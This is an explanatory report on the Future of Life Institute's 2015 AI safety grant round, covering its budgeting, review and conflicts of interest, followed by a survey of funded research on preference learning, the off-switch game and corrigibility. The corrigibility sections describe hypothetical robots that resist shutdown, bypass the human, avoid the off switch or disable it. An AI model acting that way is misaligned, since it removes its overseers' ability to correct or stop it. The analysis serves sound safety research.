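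One solution is to stretch the short projects. If A and B receive the same totals in three equal yearly payments, the first four projects cost $160,000 a year, and E fits exactly. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, helped to rework real budgets in this way. Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost some value without his help. Stretching suits a professor who can do a little of the work each summer, but it works much less well for a project that needs one full-time researcher for a year, because few people can accept a third of a salary for three years.

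The other solution is to find money that doesn't carry the condition. If an outside funder spends $40,000 on A, the fund has $40,000 free in the first year and can start E. The competition gains a project worth $120,000, and the other $80,000 comes from money that the fund could not otherwise have used. Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million helped the FLI round in this way, so its counterfactual effect may have been larger than the sum, though GiveWell did not estimate by how much.

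The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may not have used all of Musk's $6 million. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced awards of about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, but FLI now puts the total at $6.5 million. If the lower figure is right and includes all of Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk's share was about $5.3 million.

A donor who wants to pay in instalments can avoid the problem by letting the grantmaker draw some of the later money early. FLI could also have held a small second competition a year later for one- and two-year projects, although it would have had to recruit reviewers again. Being allowed to carry unspent money forward would not have helped FLI, because the shortage came in the first year.

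### What confused applicants, and what changed

GiveWell reported that some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Others did not know whether or when to negotiate the overhead cap with their universities. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers heard some of these complaints. Lempel passed them on to FLI and asked for clearer messages to applicants. He believed FLI made most of the changes he requested.

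GiveWell thought a longer schedule and more planning would have prevented some of the confusion. It also decided that in future competitions, researchers from the field should comment on the application process and on messages to applicants before anything went out. A few computer scientists could have read the call in an afternoon and pointed out that "robust" might describe much of their department's work.

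Another fault, which appeared after the awards, was that FLI issued most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how it received its own funding. It could also end a project at its yearly review. Professors with three-year projects therefore had trouble planning research and hiring people, and had to get their universities to approve those plans with only one year of funding in place. In 2017 Open Philanthropy concluded that a single multi-year grant would have been easier for grantees, though it called this a minor lesson. With a single grant, a funder can still stop a failing project by making later payments depend on satisfactory reports.

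The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a chance to apply these lessons in its second call, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017). It focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Open Philanthropy had given FLI $100,000 in May 2017, mainly to organise the competition.

| | January 2015 | December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
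| Eligible research | Anything that makes AI more robust or beneficial | Safe and beneficial AGI, or a necessary step towards it |
| Time to submit a first proposal | 38 days | 67 days |
| Project grants | $100,000–$500,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| Center grants | Up to $1.5 million or $2 million | None |
| Expected share for computer science | About 50% | About 70%, with closely related fields |
| Overhead | At most 15% | At most 15% |
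| Multi-year grants | Yearly review | Yearly review |

FLI also asked technical AI safety researchers to suggest problems, and published a list of requested projects with the call. Applicants proposing near-term work now had to explain why it was a necessary step towards safe AGI. These changes made eligibility clearer but excluded some work that had qualified in 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, a later call, also lists particular research areas, such as adversarial machine learning.

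FLI did less to address the administrative complaints. It repeated the overhead rule almost word for word, again without saying what the 15 percent applied to, and left the yearly review unchanged.

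## Choosing 37 projects from about 300 proposals

When FLI closed the first stage of its competition on 1 March 2015, it had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. It had $6 million of Musk's money to spend and hoped to name the winners by 1 July. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the response "overwhelming", given the short notice and the unusual topic.

### From a short summary to a full proposal

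Applicants entered the competition by sending the Future of Life Institute a short summary, a rough budget, and a curriculum vitae. The summary could be up to 500 words for a project and 1,000 for a center.

Expert reviewers read the applications during March, and by the 30th FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter, about 75 applicants, to write full proposals. At 400 words each, 300 summaries come to about 120,000 words, which a small group can read in four weeks. But 400 words is only enough to describe a problem and name a method, with little room to show that the method is likely to work.

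The finalists had about seven weeks to write the full proposal, which was due on 17 May. FLI asked for up to 15 pages on the research and a list of every senior team member's current and pending funding, with amounts. Reviewers could use this list to judge whether someone else was already likely to pay for the work. Applicants also suggested three referees. This helps a funder find specialists in unusual subjects within a few weeks, though applicants naturally suggest people who like their work. FLI advised applicants to state what they would produce each year, such as papers, software or events, and preferred results that were free for anyone to use.

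Outside experts then reviewed the proposals. The panel met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July. Tegmark described the 37 teams as "recommended for funding" because the Silicon Valley Community Foundation still had to approve and pay the grants.

### The odds of winning

FLI funded about 12 percent of all applicants and about half of the finalists. The awards it announced totaled about $7 million, only 7 percent of the money applicants requested, because the winners mostly had small budgets. The average applicant asked for about $333,000, while the average award, excluding the one large research center, was about $145,000.

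The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded between a fifth and a quarter of the proposals it received in those years, roughly twice FLI's overall success rate. FLI's rate was closer to that of a 2015 Google round for university researchers, which funded 113 of 805 proposals, or 14 percent, according to Google's notice *Google Faculty Research Awards* (2015).

The comparison with the NSF makes FLI look harsher than it was. NSF applicants usually write a full proposal at the start, so scientists wrote four or five full proposals for every one the agency funded. In the FLI round, they wrote about two per award, plus about six short summaries that went no further. FLI therefore took less of researchers' time per award, even though it rejected a larger share of applicants. Its low success rate is also weak evidence of the rejected proposals' quality, since a busy professor may submit a one-page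 idea that would never have justified 15 pages.

### How Open Philanthropy joined before deciding to give

Open Philanthropy hoped that being a possible donor would give it more say in the competition than FLI would otherwise have reason to allow. Before choosing the finalists, FLI asked roughly how much Open Philanthropy might contribute, which it needed to know to decide how many applicants to invite.

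Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. They concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. GiveWell reports that around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI it planned to recommend a grant of at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy's staff also talked to applicants, university AI researchers and people already working on AI safety, and passed on what they heard about the process.

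At the June panel meeting, Open Philanthropy's representatives focused on the proposals that would be funded only if Open Philanthropy contributed enough. They decided on $1,186,000, which they thought would cover every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the grant to August 2015, so FLI had announced awards that relied partly on this money a month before the grant was final.

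By waiting until after the call for proposals, Open Philanthropy could see which projects would go unfunded without its money, instead of having to guess. According to its 2017 update, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were "below the bar" for funding when it decided to recommend its grant. Dividing the $1,186,000 grant by eight gives about $148,000 per project, which is close to the average award. The comparison is rough because the panel might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other teams' budgets.

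Waiting also helped Open Philanthropy avoid funding projects that Musk would have funded. Its staff considered whether he might raise his $6 million limit once he heard how good the applications were, and they decided to give only when this seemed unlikely. If a second donor offers money too early, the first has less reason to give more, and the second donor's grant may add nothing.

The main burden was staff time, because Lempel reworked budgets and handled much of the communication with FLI. In 2017, he thought taking part had been worth the $1.186 million, but was less confident that it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it. This is a serious reservation because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff time than of money. A foundation in the same position could hire a temporary grants administrator to handle the budgets so that its program officer could concentrate on judging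 the research.

### Amodei's 11 proposals

Amodei joined the review panel. Near the end of the first round, he argued that 11 proposals should advance, and ten of them did. Open Philanthropy had the impression, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. The panel later funded four of the ten and rejected four. The other two were either rejected or withdrawn, but Open Philanthropy's notes don't show which.

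The proposals Amodei rescued did about as well as the other finalists. The panel funded four of the ten, compared with about half of the others, and if the two uncertain cases withdrew, it funded half of those it considered. If the first screening had been accurate, proposals from below the cut-off should have done clearly worse in the second round. The result suggests that reviewers had trouble telling apart the applications near the cut-off, which is understandable when each applicant had only a page.

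Ten proposals are too few to establish this, and Amodei was also on the second-round panel, where he could argue for his favourites again. The same problem weakens Open Philanthropy's conclusion that the four later awards were a sign that his presence on the panel had been beneficial. The awards would be better evidence if the other reviewers had scored those proposals without knowing which ones he supported.

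Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to attribute the four awards largely to its involvement. It was less sure how many of the eight projects below the bar had depended on its money, and it did not say whether any of the four were among them. If all eight depended on its money and the two groups didn't overlap, its involvement decided 12 of the 37 grants, almost a third, although it supplied only about a sixth of the money. A co-funder can gain a lot of influence by putting one well-prepared expert on a panel. Whether this helps the competition depends on the expert, and FLI could have limited the risk by appointing more reviewers who knew machine learning as well as Amodei did. Some applicants had complained to Open Philanthropy's advisers about who was on the panel.

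### Pressure to ask for less

FLI had advertised project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round, it emailed the finalists and urged them to keep their budgets low. It expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 projects, and a significantly higher one again for $100,000 projects. GiveWell summarised this as saying that requests under $100,000 were more likely to win, but the smallest project in the passage it quoted was $100,000.

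First-round reviewers had suggested that FLI advise finalists to keep their budgets modest. FLI explained that with so many good applications, the final reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It also told finalists that a modest grant now could help them win a follow-up grant, which it hoped to offer "in the near future". FLI did not open its second competition until December 2017, and limited it to artificial general intelligence, so cutting a budget in the hope of a quick second grant turned out to be a poor choice.

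A good argument for many small grants is that nobody in 2015 knew which lines of research would matter, and 37 teams could try more of them than ten could. More teams also meant more professors and students who had spent some time thinking about AI safety, which was one of the funders' aims.

A research project has a minimum useful size. A grant of $100,000 over three years pays about $33,000 a year. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that many of the funded projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, and that even this was less than it expected one graduate student to cost. A professor with such a grant has to find the rest of the student's salary elsewhere, and the other funder will want the student to work on its own project. The professor is therefore tempted to choose a safety project that closely resembles the laboratory's existing work.

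Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. The ones it spoke to stayed in, but others left between the rounds, including some from leading institutions whose proposals GiveWell considered strong. GiveWell never had the chance to ask them why, but it suspected that the long full proposal, the modest sums and the pressure on budgets had made applying a bad use of their time. If so, FLI probably lost people with good alternatives, since a well-funded laboratory has the least reason to write 15 pages and negotiate a special overhead rate for $100,000.

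GiveWell thought this might also partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. In the published summaries, only two projects are mainly about deep learning. One, at Georgia Tech, was a study of when an image-recognition network is likely to be wrong. The other, at Theiss Research, was about whether machines could learn moral concepts the way people do, and received the smallest grant in the round. Together they got about $140,000, or 2 percent of the money. Other winners worked on machine learning methods that might also apply to deep networks.

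Budgets may have been only part of the reason. Companies were competing for deep learning researchers in 2015 and could offer them far more than FLI could. FLI's list of computer science topics also began with verification, validity, security and control, so neural network specialists might not have realised they were invited to apply. The gap looks more serious now than it did then because the leading AI systems of 2026 are all deep neural networks.

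FLI could have avoided much of the trouble by stating its preferred grant size in the call. Researchers who needed $400,000 would not have applied, and those who needed $100,000 would have known that their chances were better. FLI could also have asked for shorter proposals from researchers requesting small sums.

### FLI as fundraiser and source of information

FLI was seeking money from Open Philanthropy and was also its main source of information on whether the competition needed that money. GiveWell described this as an inherent tension in its relationships with organisations it might fund. As a partner, FLI had reason to point out weak proposals so that Open Philanthropy could give useful advice, but because it was also raising funds, it had reason to make the applications and the review look good.

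Open Philanthropy first noticed the problem before the second round. FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had received. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, they thought the proposals were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. This could have happened without any attempt to mislead, because a reviewer who calls a proposal "high-quality" may only mean that it is respectable, while a donor may take the phrase to mean that the project is essential to the field.

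FLI gave Open Philanthropy every proposal and all the panel's written reports, so Open Philanthropy could check what it heard. GiveWell still felt that FLI had sometimes failed to point out particular issues. Reading these documents was a good safeguard, but it took a lot of work. A co-funder could get some of the same protection by asking for the scores of the dozen proposals on either side of the cut-off, because its money is likely to affect only those.

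The two organisations also misunderstood each other about the announcement. Open Philanthropy had expected more time to review the press release but had not told FLI, and it did not understand when FLI planned to publish. GiveWell called this Open Philanthropy's mistake. FLI was still run by volunteers and had no public relations professional for the grants, which GiveWell considered risky for a subject that attracted so much press. GiveWell was pleased with the coverage overall. One news story was headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, but its text was sober and included Tegmark's remark that the *Terminator* films distract from the real issues.

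### Friends among the applicants

Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts. Beckstead had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there. Five applicants had past or current ties to FHI. Applicants also submitted two proposals on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee. Two more proposals came from MIRI, whose executive director shared a house with two GiveWell research analysts.

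GiveWell published all of this, and also disclosed that one applicant was a long-time GiveWell donor and another was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Jacob Steinhardt, who, like Amodei, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, won $88,050 for a summer program. Open Philanthropy later counted eight of the 37 grants as going to people or organisations in the effective altruism community.

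The field had two small institutes and most of its experts knew each other, so a ban on reviewers with any social ties to applicants would have excluded many of the people who understood the subject. GiveWell thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. This assessment is reassuring but not independent, since GiveWell's staff had friends among the applicants and Open Philanthropy's adviser sat on the panel.

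Disclosure alone tells outsiders that a conflict of interest exists, but doesn't let them judge whether it affected the result. FLI's outside reviewers were a better protection, because most AI researchers in 2015 had no connection with effective altruism. GiveWell did not describe a recusal rule, under which a reviewer with a personal tie to an applicant leaves the room while the panel discusses that applicant. Such a rule is easy to adopt, and GiveWell could have told readers whether the panel had one.

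### What the 37 grants paid for

FLI sorted the awards into 32 project grants, four grants for conferences and education, and one center grant. The table groups them by subject instead, and some projects could fit in more than one row. The totals are approximate sums of the amounts FLI recommended in July 2015.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want and building in ethical limits | 8 | $1.4 million | Inferring preferences from behavior (Berkeley, Oxford); teaching planning software to avoid harmful side effects (Washington) |
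| Making AI reliable, secure and understandable | 9 | $1.6 million | Coping with unfamiliar situations (Oregon State); robots that explain their actions (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Theory and control of very advanced AI | 5 | $0.6 million | Simple models of the alignment problem (MIRI); guiding the growth of self-improving systems (IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory) |
| AI policy center | 1 | $1.5 million | Joint center at Oxford and Cambridge |
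| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $0.3 million | AI Impacts; possible routes to superintelligence |
| Economics and finance | 3 | $0.5 million | Trading algorithms and market crashes (Michigan); taxes in an automated economy (Stanford) |
| Law and ethics | 3 | $0.4 million | Human control of autonomous weapons; legal liability for autonomous systems |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.4 million | Summer program for gifted high-school students; summit on AI and jobs |
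| **All grants** | **37** | **$6.7 million** | |

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley received the largest project grant, $342,727, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. This was well below the advertised maximum of $500,000. More than a third of the 32 project grants were for about $100,000 or less, so the email to finalists had described the panel's preferences accurately.

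The smallest grant was $20,000, for the study of moral concepts at Theiss Research. A Cornell project got about $25,000 to study whether computational complexity (how much time and memory problems take to solve) limits how far AI can go beyond human intelligence. AI Impacts won $49,310. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. A project that small needed the money to have anyone working on it at all, whereas the same sum would hardly have changed anything at a university laboratory with a dozen students.

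Some winners disagreed about how to make AI safe. A Cambridge project studied software agents that use formal proofs to decide whether a change to their own program is safe. IDSIA argued in its proposal that such proofs rely on unrealistic assumptions about the world and run into logical paradoxes. It wanted to let a system learn from experience and test under pressure whether it kept to its limits. FLI funded both, which was sensible when nobody could yet say who was right. GiveWell was also glad to see proposals that differed from each other and from earlier work on AI safety.

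Open Philanthropy's staff favoured research on making a system's reasoning visible, on how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, on how well a system can tell when it is uncertain, and on general forecasting, though with low confidence. The panel funded at least one project on each of these subjects. It left other gaps besides deep learning. It funded no project devoted to containment (confining a dangerous system so that it can't affect the outside world) and rejected a proposal on the subject.

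The winners also included some of the most senior people in AI. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was a past president. Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. Kumar quotes Rossi saying that the program "fills a gap" in international funding. Their three grants took about a tenth of the money. Funding them made the subject more respectable than any number of grants to unknown researchers could have, but the three could probably have found research money elsewhere.

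### The center, and the planned split

The Oxford–Cambridge center, led by Nick Bostrom, received $1.5 million, more than four times as much as the largest project. The applicants proposed to develop policies for governments and companies to reduce the long-term risks of AI. They argued that governments had often regulated powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after building them. They wanted the policies to be ready before anyone built AI that broadly surpassed human abilities, because some policies might take decades to put into effect.

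The center had a large effect on how the money divided. In the call, FLI had given a rough forecast of the split:

| Area | Expected share | Actual share | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 54% | $3.6 million |
| Policy, including forecasting | 20% | 27% | $1.8 million |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 13% | $0.9 million |
| Education and outreach | 15% | 7% | $0.4 million |

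The actual shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. They also depend on how some projects are classified. A $200,000 grant to Harvard, for example, funded work that applied economic theory to the design of systems in which many AIs interact. Counting it as computer science instead of economics raises computer science to about 57 percent and lowers law, ethics and economics to about 10 percent.

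Computer science was close to the forecast by either count. Policy went over because the center alone cost more than the $1.2 million FLI had expected to spend on the whole area. The center's grant could have funded about ten more projects of average size. A policy center needs several permanent staff, and FLI had invited applications of this size. Still, FLI gave the center the full $1.5 million that one version of the call allowed while pressing computer scientists to cut their budgets to $100,000.

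Funding the center also meant that a good part of the money went to people who were already in the field. The center and two grants to MIRI staff, one for $250,000 and the other for AI Impacts, brought the total for projects led by Bostrom or MIRI to about $1.8 million, more than a quarter of the round. FHI and MIRI were natural applicants because they had done almost all AI safety work in 2014, but an open competition adds most when it finds people donors don't already know.

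Education got about half of its expected share. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists four grants in this category, worth $448,807. Less than half of that paid for teaching, with $88,050 going to the high-school program and $111,757 to a workshop where the Center for Applied Rationality would train 45 AI students in careful reasoning. The rest went to a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs and to expert workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. FLI did not publish the number of applications in each area, so the shortfall could mean that few teachers applied or that the panel disliked their proposals.

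### Seven million, six and a half, or eleven

Writers give at least three totals for the FLI round. The largest, $11 million, covers the whole program. It combines Musk's $10 million with Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million, and includes about $4 million that FLI kept for later work. Some press reports did not clearly distinguish the money donated from the money awarded in this round. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, for example, gave the impression that the 37 projects would share all of Musk's donation.

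FLI had $7.186 million available for the round, $6 million from Musk and $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy, which is close to the "about $7 million" in the July 2015 announcement. The individual recommendations add up to only about $6.7 million, nearly $500,000 less than was available. Musk's rule of $2 million a year could explain the difference. If the grants totaled $6.7 million and FLI spent all of Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk paid for about $5.5 million of them.

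The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now lists a total of $6.5 million on its page about the completed program, but does not explain why this is lower than the sum of the recommendations. A few winners may have received less than FLI first recommended, for instance after a yearly review, or FLI may have rounded down. The best figure for the choices the panel made in June 2015 is $6.7 million, though $6.5 million may be closer to what the researchers eventually received.

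## Results: machines that learn what people want

Three of the 2015 winners started from the problem that people cannot write down everything they want, so a machine has to learn some of it. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Owain Evans at Oxford both worked on improving inverse reinforcement learning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). Paul Christiano won a much smaller grant for a project on predicting a human supervisor's decisions. AI companies later trained their language models with a method closer to Christiano's project than to Russell's, though that method is only loosely connected to Christiano's grant.

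### Inferring goals from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind someone's behavior. If a driver goes ten minutes out of her way every day to avoid a toll, an algorithm can infer that she minds the toll more than the lost time.

Inferring what people want from their behavior only works if that behavior is a good guide to their goals. Algorithms usually assume that people act optimally, apart from random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gave the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An algorithm that assumes she acts optimally will conclude that she wants to smoke. It may also predict her next cigarette accurately, so checking its predictions would not expose the mistake. A more capable assistant that relied on this conclusion would only be better at supplying her with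 cigarettes. Russell's grant proposal gave a similar example about humanity as a whole, which has not yet cured cancer but does care about curing it.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in Russell's group also pointed out that a robot that learns a person's goals should not adopt them as its own. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Designers can prevent the robot from adopting the person's goals by giving it the permanent aim of maximizing the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

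The other, harder problem is that standard methods assume the person behaves as if no robot were watching. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, or what to do if the pot is left on the heat. A good teacher would slow down and demonstrate these things, but standard methods don't account for such demonstrations.

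### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treated the problem as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and θ, a number or set of numbers that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward.

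Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer does not need to reward teaching or learning separately.

In the paper's example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

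Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. Her most efficient choice is to make two staples. A robot that expects efficient demonstrations then infers only that θ is below 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, which suggests a strong preference for staples, so the robot makes 90 of them. If she instead makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each.

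| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip, 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 paperclips, 50 staples | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Teaching earns more than plain demonstration here, even though the robot was designed to learn from plain demonstration.

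The group tested the idea on a simulated robot that moved around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. For the first half of each run, a demonstrator steered the robot. The robot then steered itself from a random position. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A "teaching" demonstrator also visited other valuable areas.

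The researchers compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, with either 3 or 10 features determining what each place was worth. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the preferences instead of the true ones. The teaching demonstrator did better on regret and on two measures of how accurately the robot learned the preferences (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 on all three). These statistics rule out chance, but they do not measure how much better a real robot would perform.

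No people took part in the experiment. An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, and the teaching algorithm had access to the robot's method for interpreting them. The experiment so far shows that good teaching helps, but not that ordinary users would teach this way. The group expected experienced users to do so, which is plausible for people who have trained a robot for months but less so for new users.

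Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that one planner with incomplete information could calculate the best strategies for both players. The calculation is still hard, but it is exponentially easier than solving a general game of this type. It assumes that both players follow a plan agreed in advance, and the researchers concede that nobody can program the human to do that.

Later researchers studied what happens when humans and machines misunderstand each other. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proved that a robot does better when it takes a teaching human's behavior at face value than when it mistakes ordinary task behavior for teaching. A designer who doesn't know how users will behave therefore has some reason to build a robot that takes their behavior at face value. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis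 had a machine learn a shared goal from a partner who might act suboptimally. The machine could learn efficiently if its own choices strongly affected what happened next, because it could then create situations in which its partner's actions revealed the goal.

### The off-switch game

The same Berkeley group then asked whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) gives the robot three options: act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

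Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to a rational human who knows what the action is worth, she allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

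Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by letting a rational human decide whether to switch it off, and that it does strictly better whenever it gives some probability to its planned action being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone even if no one programs it to obey.

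The robot has a reason to defer to the human only if the human's choice gives it information about its goal. If the robot treated use of the off switch as random, waiting for the human would be no better than choosing for itself whether to act or switch off. When a robot can learn nothing more about its goal, it behaves as if it were certain that the average of its estimates was correct. Adding uncertainty without a way to reduce it therefore does not make the robot more willing to defer.

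The robot also has less reason to defer as it grows more confident or the human makes more mistakes. The table extends the example to a human who decides wrongly 5 percent of the time.

| Robot's estimate of the action | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
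| Certain to be +10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In the top row, the robot does better to switch itself off once the human is wrong more than 43 percent of the time. In the middle row, it does better to bypass her once she is wrong more than 2 percent of the time.

The paper gives a general formula for a robot whose estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

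Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, E[π′] is the average of this, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgment increase the advantage. Confidence that the action is clearly good or clearly bad reduces it.

Sometimes a robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Designers also can't simply make every robot extremely uncertain, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the group's simulations, this loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the idea to very capable systems.

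*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It called the bell curve and the original model of human error typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examined incomplete information, which is important in practice. In the worked example, a human who knew no more than the robot would go by the average of −2 and always switch it off, so deferring would be worth 0 instead of 6.

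### An error in the robot's goal

A robot that acts alone does little harm if it has good reason to be confident, but it is dangerous if its confidence comes from a mistake by its builders. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with support from MIRI, works through a case of this mistaken confidence. An "incorrigible" system is one that resists correction or shutdown.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ, which the human knows, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has put in a plus sign instead of a minus. The faulty robot then calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

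The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but both of its possible values are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. Adding an off switch does not help, because both values are better than 0. In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1. It loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

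Carey then made the robot shut down automatically on command, without deciding whether it should. The human could now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignored her. This earned 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the robot worked and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route on which nobody gets a chance to press the button, if it can find one. A large reward for shutting down leads even a working robot to shut down and do nothing useful. Carey also tried setting the reward for shutdown equal to what the robot expected to earn by continuing. This failed whenever the robot could gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by reusing its parts.

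The Berkeley group had anticipated part of the objection. *The Off-Switch Game* warned that an overconfident robot would be difficult to correct, but left the problem of errors in the robot's model to future work. It acknowledged that if the robot had other ways to learn about its goal, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and three members of the group proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period while it checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey answered that an error in the model can also undermine this check, because a robot that can't distinguish two actions may score perfectly on its predictions and then keep performing the wrong one.

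Because Carey chose the numbers to make the game a losing one, they don't show how often real programmers make such errors. The objection is still serious, because people mostly need an off switch when something has gone wrong, and the theorem only covers a robot whose model is right. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cited Carey's result when it listed corrigibility as a direction for further research. Carey thought it quite feasible to combine the cooperative approach with a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately. A designer who does this should rely on the module when the stakes are high.

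### People who procrastinate or have the facts wrong

Evans and colleagues modeled two ways that people make systematic mistakes, by holding false beliefs and by making plans they later abandon. The Berkeley papers had mostly assumed that people's mistakes are random.

They modeled abandoned plans using hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward that arrives after a delay of *d* is multiplied by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. With *d* in days and *k* equal to 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

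A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change of mind, and a "sophisticated" one does. In the paper's invented neighborhood, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to a closer branch of the same chain. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the store.

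A standard algorithm has to treat such detours as random. Evans and colleagues' program took many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight, calculated how likely each was to produce the observed route, and used Bayes' rule to find the most probable ones. Sometimes more than one explanation remained plausible. If a noodle shop near the café was closed, Beth might have been avoiding temptation, or she might have walked to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

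To test whether these inferences were sensible, the researchers asked people to interpret the same routes. One group of 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. The three most likely explanations for each route according to those 71 people matched the program's, and both rankings put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

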